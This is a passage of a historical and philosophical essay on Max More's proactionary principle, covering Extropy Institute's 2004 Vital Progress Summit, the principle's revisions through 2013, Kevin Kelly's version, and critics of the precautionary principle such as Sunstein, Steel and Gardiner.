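The summit took place on a website from 15 to 29 February. A week beforehand, Vita-More's *Nominate/Suggest Catalysts for VP Summit!* (2004) explained the arrangements to the Extropian email list. The keynote participants would post opening statements, which anyone who registered could discuss in a "Workshop". About 30 invited "Catalysts" would provoke the discussion, pass good ideas to the keynote writers and ask other participants to do research for them. The Catalysts would also have a separate "Production Room", where they would combine the statements, the discussion and their own thoughts into a final product.

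Extropy Institute announced thirteen keynote participants: More, Vita-More, Bailey, de Grey, Freitas, Kurzweil, Minsky, Peterson, the law professor Michael Shapiro, the biologist Lee Silver, the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock, the gerontologist Roy Walford and Michael West, who ran a cloning and stem cell company. The published draft of the principle lists ten of them as keynote participants and thanks Minsky, Silver and West only for their support. Presumably those three did not write statements. None of the thirteen was there to defend *Beyond Therapy* or the precautionary principle, so any opposition in the promised "discussion and debate" would have had to come from other participants.

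The institute promised a "crisp and concise response" to the precautionary principle, a statement of policy and values to counter *Beyond Therapy*, and a collection of links to sympathetic organisations and journalists. Course materials for schools and colleges would follow. The press release also called the planned reply a "ProActionary Statement".

### Kurzweil's keynote

On 18 February, a website published Kurzweil's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004) and introduced it as a response to *Beyond Therapy*. But Kurzweil mentions neither that report nor the precautionary principle. He argues against Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and much of the statement repeats what he had said in 2000.

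McKibben had written that people already have enough technology, and compared progress to beer: one is good, two may be better, but eight are a mistake. Kurzweil replies that this ignores how much suffering technology could still relieve. He also rejects Joy's proposal to give up particular fields. Nanotechnology, he argues, is where the general trend towards smaller components leads, and many separate projects are pursuing it for different reasons, so there is no single programme to stop. He repeats his warning that a ban would drive the work underground, and adds that only a totalitarian government could enforce one.

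Kurzweil thinks an ordinary college laboratory could already make a pathogen more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he considers unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge of all" because nothing is more powerful than intelligence. But he objects that Joy and McKibben imagine future weapons attacking today's unprepared world. He expects that by the time grey goo exists, there will also be "blue goo", police nanomachines that fight it. People have kept computer viruses under control because the necessary knowledge is widely available. He concludes that society's highest priority this century should be keeping defensive technology ahead of misuse, with ethical and legal standards as part of the defence.

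The comparison with computer viruses is too reassuring. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines within hours, and owners can restore a ruined computer from a backup, but doctors have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while people are dying. The statement is also vague about how to get ahead, although Kurzweil endorses Merkle's scheme to make replicators depend on codes from a secure server.

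Kurzweil and the Council both invoked Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* but drew opposite lessons from it. The Council saw people whom drugs and genetic design had left content and empty, while Kurzweil saw a warning against giving up the pursuit of knowledge. The novel supports both readings, since its rulers drug the population and also suppress science.

### Who wrote the principle

More published his draft within about three months. Version 1.0 names him as the author and describes the text as "based in large part" on the summit, including the keynote statements and the participants' discussions. In May 2004 Fight Aging! gave a similar account, in which the principle "came together as an idea" at the summit and More expressed it. More kept to this account in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, where he writes that the principle "emerged out of a critical discussion" at the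 summit and that "we recognized the need" for an alternative.

More wrote the text, so the principle can fairly be called his, but he did not claim to have thought of everything in it. How much came from others is unknown. The drafting was supposed to happen in the summit's Production Room, and More did not credit any clause to a particular participant in his acknowledgements.

It is also unknown who coined "proactionary". The earliest known use is in the press release of 14 February, which credits no one. The summit opened the next day, so the word did not come out of its discussions, and someone at the institute had evidently already decided to reply with a rival principle or something like it. Vita-More is a plausible source, since her 2001 coalition was called Pro-Act, but More is just as plausible.

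The draft differs from what the institute had advertised. It never mentions *Beyond Therapy*, Kass, cloning or stem cells. Its examples come mostly from the environmental dispute: pesticides, chlorine, modified crops and Alar, a chemical that American apple growers gave up in 1989 after a public outcry. More explains that an alternative was urgent because precaution had become part of many environmental treaties and regulations. That is a sound reason for arguing against the principle instead of Joy's essay, since officials could use precaution to refuse a permit, while Joy could only persuade people.

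The precautionary principle was gaining ground that spring. American business objected to new European plans for regulating scientific risks, and on 12 May Rifkin (2004) defended them in *A precautionary tale*. He called precaution the most radical idea about humanity's relationship to nature since the Enlightenment. The organisers of Extro-5 had wanted a "New Enlightenment", so both sides believed the dispute was about much more than chemicals.

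A principle for weighing risks was less useful in the dispute over embryos, as one of More's first readers pointed out. On 16 May Stephen Gordon commented on the draft at Fight Aging! and recalled a formula that the American judge Learned Hand had used in a 1947 negligence case. Roughly, a person has to take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Arguments about precaution are usually about *P*. In embryonic stem-cell research, Gordon observed, *P* is 100 percent, because taking the cells destroys the embryo. People disagree only about how bad that loss is and how much good a ban would prevent.

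Gordon told a story from West's book to show how far apart the two sides could be. In a debate in 2002, West had asked a doctor who represented the Catholic position which death he hated more, that of a child who needed stem cells or that of an embryo a few days old. The doctor said he would ultimately choose the death of the child, and West was horrified. Weighing costs and benefits more carefully would not have resolved their disagreement, but Gordon still supported the method and expected society to rely on it more than on doctrine.

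### The end of Extropy Institute

The institute had described the summit as the first in a series, and its website continued to list a second as "Scheduled for Winter 2005". The second summit apparently never took place, since the institute's later list of its initiatives includes only the 2004 summit.

On 3 May 2006, Vita-More (2006) told members in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed" and had voted unanimously to close it. The website would become a library. She ranked the proactionary principle "first and foremost" among the institute's ideas for its potential, and said the next step was to make it known worldwide. She hoped it would bridge the gap between conservative and progress-oriented views, a gentler aim than that of the 2001 counter-offensive.

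Sympathisers were sorry to see the institute go. A libertarian blogger, in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), put the word "victory" in quotation marks. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* condenses the precautionary principle to "never do anything for the first time" and the proactionary principle to moving forward and letting human creativity solve new problems as they arise. More's own text was more qualified, and he was still changing it in November 2005, when he told the email list that he was halfway through a book centred on the principle and asked for comments on an "almost-final" version.

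## The text of the principle and its revisions, 2004 to 2013

Max More published at least five versions of the proactionary principle between 2004 and 2013. All place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. But he kept changing the instructions for ranking risks, forecasting them and making up for harm, and some of the changes brought his principle closer to the precautionary texts he wanted it to replace.

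### The draft of 2004

Version 1.0, the draft for public comment, opens by stating that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". When someone proposes a restriction, people should therefore judge risks and opportunities by the available science, and count both the costs of the restriction and the opportunities it would rule out. They should favour measures in proportion to the probability and size of the impact, and protect the freedom to experiment.

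More then breaks the principle down into seven factors. In plain words:

1. Whoever wants to restrict a technology has to prove the case, and everyone should examine the proposal closely.
2. Judge risks by science and not by popular perception, and allow for common errors in reasoning.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Hold natural and technological risks to the same standard, and count the benefits of technology in full.
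5. Estimate what people would lose by giving up a technology, and what the substitutes would cost and risk, including indirect and widely spread effects.
6. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly likely and severe. If the activity also has benefits, give the harm less weight to the extent that people can adapt to it. Keep any restriction in proportion to the probable effects.
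7. When choosing among restrictions, put people and other intelligent life before other species, and non-lethal threats to human health before threats to the environment alone, "within reasonable limits". Put immediate threats before distant ones. Prefer the measure with the highest expectation value, by putting more certain threats before less certain ones and lasting harm before passing harm.

An expectation value is the size of an effect multiplied by its probability.

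The European Commission would have found much of this acceptable, since it had already asked for proportionate measures and a comparison of the costs of acting and not acting. The main differences are the general burden of proof, the low priority of hypothetical threats and the double condition in the sixth factor. Max More argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable and "therefore" its opponents must prove their case. That does not follow by itself, because health is valuable too, and the Wingspread group could use the same reasoning to put the burden on the innovator.

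The insecticidal maize discussed earlier shows the practical difference. Under Rio's Principle 15, the possible loss of a rare butterfly could justify a border of ordinary maize before anyone had done field studies. Under More's draft, whoever wants the border has to show that serious harm is significantly likely, which the one laboratory experiment on caterpillars probably cannot do. The government would also have to consider that farmers without the maize might spray an insecticide that also kills caterpillars. If the field studies are inconclusive, farmers keep planting the maize, probably without the border.

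### The six charges against precaution

Most of the draft is an attack on the precautionary principle. More makes six charges:

- **Worst cases.** Its supporters imagine a release of chemicals or modified organisms ending in disaster, and assume that refraining from it will have no disastrous consequences.
- **Distraction.** It draws money, time and effort away from dangers that people know to be real, such as infection and hunger.
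- **Harmless restrictions.** Its supporters assume that regulation does no damage to health. But people in richer countries are healthier, so a rule that slows the economy can make them sicker.
- **Nature over humanity.** It ignores the benefits of technology and judges synthetic chemicals more harshly than natural ones. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all of people's exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones.
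- **The burden of proof.** It makes innovators prove safety after its very name has cast them as reckless, while activists do not have to answer for the results of too much caution. More's example is the Environmental Working Group, which opposed pesticides because of trace residues. He thinks it overlooked the probability that restricting pesticides would increase cancer rates.
- **The common law.** Courts hold people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. Precaution works like a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before trial, but without the court and without liability for the harm the order does. More credits Kazman with developing this point.

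More argues that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays, and no way to travel farther than they could walk. He prefers to deal with side effects by "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition".

In his chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader* (edited by More and Vita-More, 2013), More expanded his list of the precautionary principle's failures to eight. He folded the charge about worst cases into the one about the burden of proof, and the charge about the common law into a complaint that precaution forbids trade-offs. He also added that the precautionary principle is vague, that it does not require reliable methods, and that it invites corruption, since regulators who can demand any amount of testing can use that power selectively. More also argues that if the precautionary principle endangers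 health by blocking useful technology, then it requires people to prevent its own use.

### The lecture on nanotechnology

On 20 July 2005, More gave a lecture at a workshop in Lincoln, Vermont, on how to regulate nanotechnology, which he called "naughty and nice". He published it as *Proactionary Nano-Policy* (More, 2006). The lecture explains why the later versions of the principle contain so much about method.

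More starts from psychology. He says human brains evolved to deal with repeated threats and to learn from particular events, and that they handle abstractions and extremely rare events badly. The published lecture lists 18 biases, from overconfidence to groupthink. More also makes Kazman's point that regulators fear approving a harmful drug more than holding back a good one.

More proposes structuring decisions so that the biases do less damage. He recommends *Principles of Forecasting*, in which Scott Armstrong examined how reliable different forecasting methods are and which problems they suit. He also wants organisations to appoint a devil's advocate to prepare and present the case against a proposal. More says that almost nobody does this, although he calls it "an amazingly effective procedure".

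These suggestions are sensible, and a supporter of precaution could adopt them all. But they are in tension with More's own ranking of risks. If people are bad at thinking about extremely rare events, a good procedure should give those events extra attention, whereas More's third factor gives proven threats priority over hypothetical ones.

More told the workshop that the proactionary principle is not inherently biased against either innovation or caution. That is true of most of the procedure but not of the burden of proof, under which innovation prevails whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

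More's main worry about nanotechnology was its military and terrorist uses, and he doubted that regulation would help much against them, since nobody would submit a "nano-terrorist device" to the FDA for approval. He suggested industry standards, self-regulation, public scorecards and pressure from ethical investment funds as alternatives to restriction. Terrorists would also ignore these measures, which, like Foresight's voluntary guidelines, could at most make careless companies safer.

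### From seven factors to five

Version 1.2, which More dated nine days after the lecture, refers to "nine component principles" but lists ten. When he sent another draft to the Extropian list in November 2005, he said the previous version had seven.

| Version | Components | Burden of proof | People and nature | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 (1.0) | Seven factors | First factor | People before other species; human health before the environment | |
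| 29 July 2005 (1.2) | Ten, though it announces nine | First component | As in 2004 | Adds forecasting methods, input from everyone affected, simplicity and a review date |
| November 2005 | Ten | First component | As in 2004 | Adds respect for people's different values; merges the rule on proven threats into the ranking |
| March 2008 | Ten | First component | Human health before the environment | Drops the ranking of species; restrictions must be as narrow as possible while still effective |
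| 2013 | Five "Pro-Actions" | Preamble | No ranking | Adds restitution and the tracking of forecasts; drops simplicity and the set review date |

The opening statement also changed in 2005. In 2004 it set conditions only for people who proposed restrictions, but in version 1.2 it describes the responsibilities of anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, so it applies to innovators too. More also replaced the instruction to "protect" people's freedom to experiment with one to give a "high priority" to their freedom to learn, innovate and advance. The new wording is weaker because a high priority can give way to a higher one. He went back to "protect" in the short forms he wrote for *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* and repeated in 2013.

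The new section on forecasting in version 1.2 closely follows the lecture. Forecasters should disclose their procedure, choose disinterested experts, and use devil's advocates and review panels. In 2013 More added reference-class forecasting, predicting a project's outcome from the record of similar ones. This works well for a new bridge or another cholesterol drug, but is of little use for the first machine of its kind because there are no earlier cases.

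Version 1.2 also introduced a "trigger" to make decision makers revisit a decision once conditions might have changed. In 2008 More added that the review should come early enough for "effective and affordable corrective action". This phrase is important for irreversible harm, which a late review cannot correct. It does not appear in the 2013 chapter, where he asks organisations to compare their forecasts with outcomes and to keep tracking a technology after its release.

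More gave no reason for removing the ranking of human health over the environment. The ranking was the part most likely to offend environmentalists. He had complained that precaution favoured nature over humanity, and critics could have said that his ranking did the reverse. The 2013 chapter puts proven threats to "human health and environmental quality" together, ahead of hypothetical risks to either.

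Econlib (2007), an economics website, recommended More's essay that February. More had compared the principle to a set of nested dolls, and the website picked three parts as "the best of the Russian dolls": the rule about proven threats, the equal treatment of natural and technological risks, and the old ranking, which begins with human life.

The burden of proof moved to the preamble with little change in meaning. Its wording in the 2013 chapter is nearly the same as in 2004, and More still thinks people should be "boldly stepping ahead". But none of the five Pro-Actions mentions the burden of proof. A government could follow all five and still require companies to prove that their products are safe, which would be hard under the ten principles of 2008.

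Restitution was missing from the earlier versions. In 2004 More praised compensation and the common law but included neither in the seven factors. Under the revised version, the producer of a harmful technology, or the user if at fault, should pay for the damage quickly. This gives companies a reason to be careful even without restrictions, as long as they can afford to pay for the harm.

In the 2013 chapter, More also writes that "major policy changes" are harder to justify when a situation is uncertain or unstable. This rule sounds precautionary. Like supporters of precaution, More fears the unintended consequences of interfering with a complex system. But he treats uncertainty as a reason for governments to hold back from intervening, while they treat it as a reason for companies to hold back from innovating.

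### Kelly's five points

Kevin Kelly, the Wired editor who had spoken at the Extropians' 1997 conference, wrote his own version of the principle in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, an undated Technium post on his website. He credits More with the original, reduces its ten components to five, and says he has simplified the principle so much that More "may not recognize it". He published a revised version of the five points in his book *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010).

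Kelly's main argument is that small trials can miss a technology's harms, because these often appear only when large numbers of people use it. Early motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but the larger problems, such as polluted air and long commutes, came with hundreds of thousands of cars. Kelly concludes that the right response to a new idea is "to immediately try it out", and to keep testing it for as long as people use it.

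He is probably right that small trials miss such effects. But if the harm appears only when a technology is nearly everywhere, people discover it when the technology is hardest to give up. Societies that have built suburbs around the car, for example, cannot easily do without it.

Kelly also opposes bans because he thinks they fail. He looked for large-scale prohibitions of technology over the past thousand years and found about 40, most of which did not last. Japan banned guns for three centuries, but later bans were much shorter. He plots the length of the bans against the year they began and concludes that they are getting shorter as technology speeds up.

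The chart can't support that conclusion, because Kelly includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began in 1600 could have lasted 300 years and still be included, while one that began in 1950 had to end within 60 years to be included by the time he published. The later bans on the chart would therefore look short even if the typical length of bans had not changed.

More had not published a list of five by March 2008, when his principle still had ten components, so Kelly's five points appear to have come first. The two lists are similar:

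| Kelly, 2010 | More, 2013 |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | Be Objective and Comprehensive |
| Continual assessment | Revisit and Revise |
| Prioritisation of risks, including natural ones | Prioritize Natural and Human Risks |
| Rapid correction of harm | Make Response and Restitution Proportionate |
| Redirection instead of prohibition | No separate heading; included under Embrace Diverse Input |

Kelly had used the word "Pro-Actions" on his website, where he also wrote that people could turn the daily use of technologies into "large scale experiments". More uses nearly the same phrase in 2013. Restitution appears in Kelly's list but in none of More's earlier ones. More's chapter doesn't mention Kelly, but it seems likely that More borrowed from him, as Kelly had borrowed from More.

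Kelly's five points leave out two of More's most important rules, one assigning the burden of proof and the other requiring that harm be likely and severe before anyone restricts a technology. But Kelly opposes bans more firmly than More, who allows them in some circumstances. Kelly would always look for a better use for the technology, for example by moving the insecticide DDT from cotton fields to the walls of houses in malarial regions.

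Kelly also writes in *What Technology Wants* that the self-copying machines, organisms and programs that worried Joy can turn tiny effects into major upheavals so quickly that it "complicates our ability" to try them out in the present. His method depends on correcting mistakes as they appear, and he admits that people may not have time to do this with these technologies.

### Two risks under the ranking rules

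Suppose a regulator can stop only one of two activities, at the same cost. One is the sale of a pesticide that is sure to kill 1,000 people. The other is a planned virus experiment with a 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 from the pesticide and 8 million from the experiment.

These are the results under the rules of the 2004 draft:

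| Rule | What the regulator should stop |
|---|---|
| People before other species | No preference |
| Immediate threats before distant ones | The pesticide, since people are already using it |
| Proven threats before hypothetical ones | The pesticide |
| More certain threats before less certain ones | The pesticide |
| Lasting harm before passing harm | The experiment, if extinction counts as more lasting than 1,000 deaths |
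| Highest expectation value | The experiment, by a factor of 8,000 |

More's wording makes the conflict worse. He tells people to look for the highest expected benefit "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". That works if the threats are equally large, since a certain loss of 1,000 lives is worse than a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000. But when the threats differ greatly in size, the more certain one can have a much lower expected loss. The pesticide would be the greater expected loss only if the experiment had less than a one in 8 million chance of killing everyone.

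He may have had only threats of similar size in mind, though he doesn't say so. In 2013 he lists the rules side by side and replaces "expectation value" with the greatest payoff for the resources invested. This removes the faulty "by", but the rules still conflict, because stopping the experiment has the greater payoff and the pesticide is the more certain threat. He doesn't explain which rule should take priority.

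In a paper on the precautionary and proactionary principles, Holbrook and Briggle distinguish between using a principle to guide a decision and using it to determine one. A regulator can use More's list as a guide to considering timing, certainty and size, but the list cannot determine the decision in this case. A regulator who wanted to stop either activity could quote a rule in support. In 2013 More complained that precaution "has to be applied selectively and inconsistently", but his own ranking has the same weakness.

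The experiment might not reach the ranking stage. In every version, More allows restrictions only if the harm has "both significant probability and severity". Killing everyone is clearly severe, but someone who wants to stop the experiment must also argue that 0.1 percent is a significant probability, and More never gives a number. If a regulator set the threshold at 1 percent, the experiment would go ahead however many people it might kill.

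Setting separate thresholds for probability and size differs from weighing them together, which More's opening statement recommends. When people multiply the two, an enormous loss can make up for a low probability, but separate thresholds rule this out. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic test makes sense only if probability and size are weighed together.

Small risks also add up. If 100 independent experiments each had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9.5 percent. A regulator who judged them one at a time against a 1 percent threshold would approve them all.

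A defender of More could reply that "significant" should depend on what is at stake, so that 0.1 percent is significant when everyone might die. The rule on adaptation supports this reading a little, since nobody can adapt to extinction, so the regulator would have no reason to discount the harm. This reading would also be easy to write into the text. But More wanted to stop opponents from using remote possibilities to block technology, and a more flexible threshold would do less to stop them.

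The burden of proof is also a problem because nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. An opponent of the experiment may therefore have only a theoretical argument. More asks for evidence based on "available science", but there may be very little such evidence about the worst risks.

### What the 2013 chapter says about extinction

In his chapter, More writes with some impatience that certain transhumanists have become "excessively focused on hypothetical risks and apocalyptic imaginings". He finds it curious that people who welcome rapid progress also think it could lead to human extinction, though it is consistent to think that a powerful technology can do great good or great harm.

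He names three ways it might happen: a superintelligent AI that wipes out people, runaway self-copying nanomachines, and engineered viruses that are extremely infectious and extremely deadly. He adds asteroid strikes, huge tsunamis and gamma-ray bursts, in keeping with his rule that natural and technological risks deserve equal treatment. He writes that people should discuss all of these, but not so obsessively that they end up siding with supporters of the precautionary principle.

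More's answer is that "stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky". He argues that if some groups are going to try to make superbugs, others had better develop faster and more powerful ways to identify and defeat them. He had made much the same argument in 2000 about every dangerous technology, and it is still a good one for research on vaccines and detectors.

The defence against a hostile superintelligence is less clear. In 2000 More had at least called for preventive measures against rogue AI. In 2013 he said that extinction risks show the need to combine "vigorous technological advance" with wise decisions, and offered the proactionary principle as the way to do this. But he didn't exempt extinction from the double threshold or from the rule about proven threats. The last Pro-Action, Revisit and Revise, works only if people survive to compare the forecast with the outcome.

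In his strongest point in this passage, he suggests that progress in many fields may have slowed, and that delays of years or decades determine whether people alive today survive. But he does not compare the deaths caused by delay with the risk that stopping development would remove.

### How More quotes his opponents

More dates the Wingspread Statement to 1999 in the 2004 draft and to 1988 in the 2013 chapter. IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the correct date, 23 to 25 January 1998.

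More also misquotes the statement in 2004. It calls for measures even if some causal links "are not fully established scientifically", and he leaves out "fully". Without it, the rule seems to apply only where there is no good evidence, whereas the original also covers cases where the evidence is good but incomplete. The omission may not have originated with More, because Sunstein's article for the Cato Institute has the same omission and also calls the statement a "Declaration", as More does, though Sunstein gives the right year. More restored "fully" in 2013, when his wording matched the fact sheet by Raffensperger and colleagues.

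More also cuts the Rio Declaration short, ending his quotation at "cost-effective measures" with a full stop and no sign of an omission. The original continues "to prevent environmental degradation", words that Kelly includes in his book. Without them, a reader could mistake a rule about the environment for one about technology in general. The cut is less misleading than it might be, because More keeps the conditions about serious damage and cost and tells his readers that these conditions set Rio apart.

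The most extreme rule in the 2004 draft has no source. More labels it an "alternative formulation", and it would permit no new technology unless people could "scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result". None of the precautionary texts from Rio to Brussels contains this sentence. It may be More's own summary of what he thought precaution meant in practice, but he places it beside the Wingspread quotation and treats both as examples of the principle's stronger form. The sentence remains in version 1.2.

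By 2013 More had replaced it with a rule that calls for action even if harm is unlikely, which Holm and Harris wrote for their letter to Nature. He describes this as a "well-known version" that they "presented". O'Neill also passed it off as a common definition, but at least mentioned that it came from a critique. More's readers could not tell from his text that Holm and Harris opposed the principle they were defining.

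More's way of sorting the texts adds to the confusion. In 2004 he called a precautionary rule weak if it covered only serious or irreversible harm, and strong if it covered any harm. Whether the rule required anyone to act made no difference. The Holm and Harris rule is limited to serious or irreversible harm, so it would be weak by this test, even though it demands measures against unlikely dangers.

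He treated Joy more fairly. In the 2005 lecture he quotes Joy at length, including Joy's admission that enforcing relinquishment would create tension with privacy. But he also says that Joy's view is called "precautionary relinquishment" and presents it as a version of the precautionary principle, although Joy had not relied on any general rule about uncertainty.

The most significant omission is the end of the Wingspread Statement, which More never quotes. In the text published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, the last lines require an open process that includes "potentially affected parties" and considers every alternative, "including no action". In 2013 he quotes a shortened version and remarks that it contains no call for a balanced or comprehensive assessment. He is right that the statement never mentions the benefits of the activity, but it does require people to compare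 alternatives. From July 2005 onward, his own principle calls for decision makers to consider the interests of "all potentially affected parties" and every reasonable alternative, "including no action".

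## Defenders of precaution and other critics reply

Philosophers had begun to answer most of More's charges before he made them. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) responded to risk analysts who feared that precaution was displacing science. One of these analysts, a past president of the Society for Risk Analysis, had compared the dispute to that between evolution and creationism. The paper answers the charges that the precautionary principle is ill-defined, absolutist, a value judgement and unscientific, and that it leads people to take more risks. More later made versions of most of these charges and added that precaution ignores the benefits of technology.

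### Vagueness and science

Sandin and colleagues partly accept the charge of vagueness. They think other rules, such as reducing a risk only when science justifies it, are just as vague on paper, but courts and agencies have had much longer to settle what those rules mean. They would make precaution more specific by requiring any government that adopts it to say which hazards it covers, how much evidence is enough, which measures it can lead to, and whether officials must take those measures or may choose to.

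They also distinguish rules that prescribe action, such as Wingspread's, from rules that only limit how people may argue, such as Rio's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein considers a rule like Rio's trivial because everyone already follows it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), replies that it excludes any decision method that stalls whenever the science is uncertain.

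Calling precaution unscientific can mean that it contradicts science, as creationism does, or only that it isn't based on science, like a judgement about a painting. Sandin and colleagues put every rule for acting on evidence in the second group, because no experiment can show how much evidence justifies a ban. Two officials can read the same studies and give them the same weight, yet one may act on a strong suspicion while the other waits for proof. Sandin and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure scientists should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A false alarm is usually the worse mistake in pure science, but for a regulator, overlooking a poison may be worse.

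This answers More's demand that people judge risks by the available science, since both officials do, but it does not defend every kind of precaution. Some supporters of precaution want people to give evidence of harm more weight than equally good evidence of safety. Harris and Holm objected in 2002 that this would distort people's beliefs about the world, which is a good objection to anyone who applies the rule to science itself.

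### Sunstein and the charge of paralysis

The strongest independent case against precaution is Sunstein's (2003) *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, which argues that the strong version of the principle should be rejected because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

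If a poor country bans pesticides to protect the environment, for example, crops could fail and people could starve. Similarly, a country that rejects nuclear power out of caution and burns coal instead may well have chosen the deadlier option. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, puts the deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about 35 soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

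People often miss such trade-offs because they focus on one danger at a time. Sunstein adds in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that social influence and peer pressure strengthen some fears and weaken others, so different cultures worry about very different risks. A hostile magazine review, America's *Laws of Fear*, accused Sunstein of taking industry's side and cited more than 60,000 American deaths a year from industrial toxins. If that figure is right, it is a reason to regulate those toxins, but it doesn't justify a rule that also forbids regulating them.

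Sandin and colleagues answer that the problem is how people frame the decision. Someone who considers pesticides without considering food will decide badly under any rule, including one that maximises expected benefits. They therefore want people to apply precaution to precautionary measures too. Steel objects that even when an official considers the pesticide and the famine together, strong precaution still rules out both the pesticide and the ban.

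Another defence is to ignore very small risks. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring that gives each person one chance in 10¹⁹ of cancer over a lifetime. If all eight billion people ate it, the expected number of cancers would be less than one billionth. No sensible person would ban it, so supporters of precaution can disregard risks below a minimum probability, called a *de minimis* threshold. Steel objects that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects are also likely enough to pass the threshold, as famine would be.

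A fixed threshold could also allow a small chance of killing everyone, as could More's requirement that harm be significantly probable as well as severe. Sandin and colleagues expect supporters of precaution to choose a lower threshold than their opponents, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Martin Peterson, one of the five defenders, later changed sides. In 2006 he argued that no serious version of precaution is consistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice, and he then published *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replied that Peterson's proof assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and say which are more likely, but precaution is meant for cases where they can't.

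Sunstein (2005) wants governments to keep taking precautions. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators facing such risks might do best to identify the worst case under each policy and choose the policy that eliminates the worst of these. He also allows for irreversible harms and margins of safety. For ordinary risks, he recommends weighing costs and benefits closely.

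Max More could agree with nearly all of Sunstein's criticism. But Sunstein would let a possible catastrophe of unknown probability override the usual weighing of costs, and More's principle has no such exception.

### Maximin and Gardiner's core

Sunstein's exception rests on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them.

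Maximin is a poor general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 in good circumstances and 5 in bad ones. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if bad circumstances have only a 1 percent chance, the second option yields 14.9 on average and the first yields about 7.

Other rules could also be called precautionary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, another of the five defenders, described a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the land animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

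| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. The last column is for a rival rule, minimax regret. "Regret" is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in the same circumstances. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 points if the treatment would have worked, whereas adding the iron never has a regret above 5. Minimax regret therefore recommends the iron. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits, the loss Max More most wanted people to count.

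In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify a core of cases in which maximin is reasonable. Drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, he set four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises roughly as follows:

- People can't know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
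- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic and not mere fantasies.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a householder pays a tolerable premium to avoid a ruinous loss. Gardiner thinks the same conditions explain the debate over climate change, in which people disagree mainly about whether those conditions hold.

Joy's relinquishment doesn't clearly meet Gardiner's conditions. Nobody in 2000 had reliable probabilities for a runaway replicator, and extinction is unacceptable. But More cared a great deal about the cures and longer lives that relinquishment would forgo. He also denied that it guaranteed any minimum, because hidden groups might build the machines anyway. Freitas's narrower moratorium fits the conditions better because it would sacrifice little, but people would still have to observe it.

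Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. He reads them as requiring a precaution that costs very little and is sure to prevent the catastrophe, and nearly any rule would recommend such a precaution. The conditions give little guidance when a precaution is expensive or might fail, as is true of most real ones. *There is no core to precaution*, another reply to Gardiner, uses practices from navigation to argue that no single rule can capture what careful people do.

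### Steel's tests of consistency and cost

Steel's own proposal is a template with three blanks: how bad the harm is, how good the evidence is, and what precaution follows. Each way of filling them in produces a version of the principle. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which he defines by two tests. Under "consistency", the version that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it. Under "efficiency", people should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass the consistency test.

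The tests can be applied to the insecticidal maize. Under one of Steel's sample versions, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, people should substitute an alternative if feasible. If the maize pollen endangers a rare butterfly, this version might recommend going back to ordinary maize. But if farmers would then spray an insecticide that also endangers the butterfly, the same version recommends against ordinary maize, and the measure fails. A border of unsprayed ordinary maize around each field could pass. If a narrow border protects the butterfly as well as a wide one, the narrow one is preferable on grounds of efficiency.

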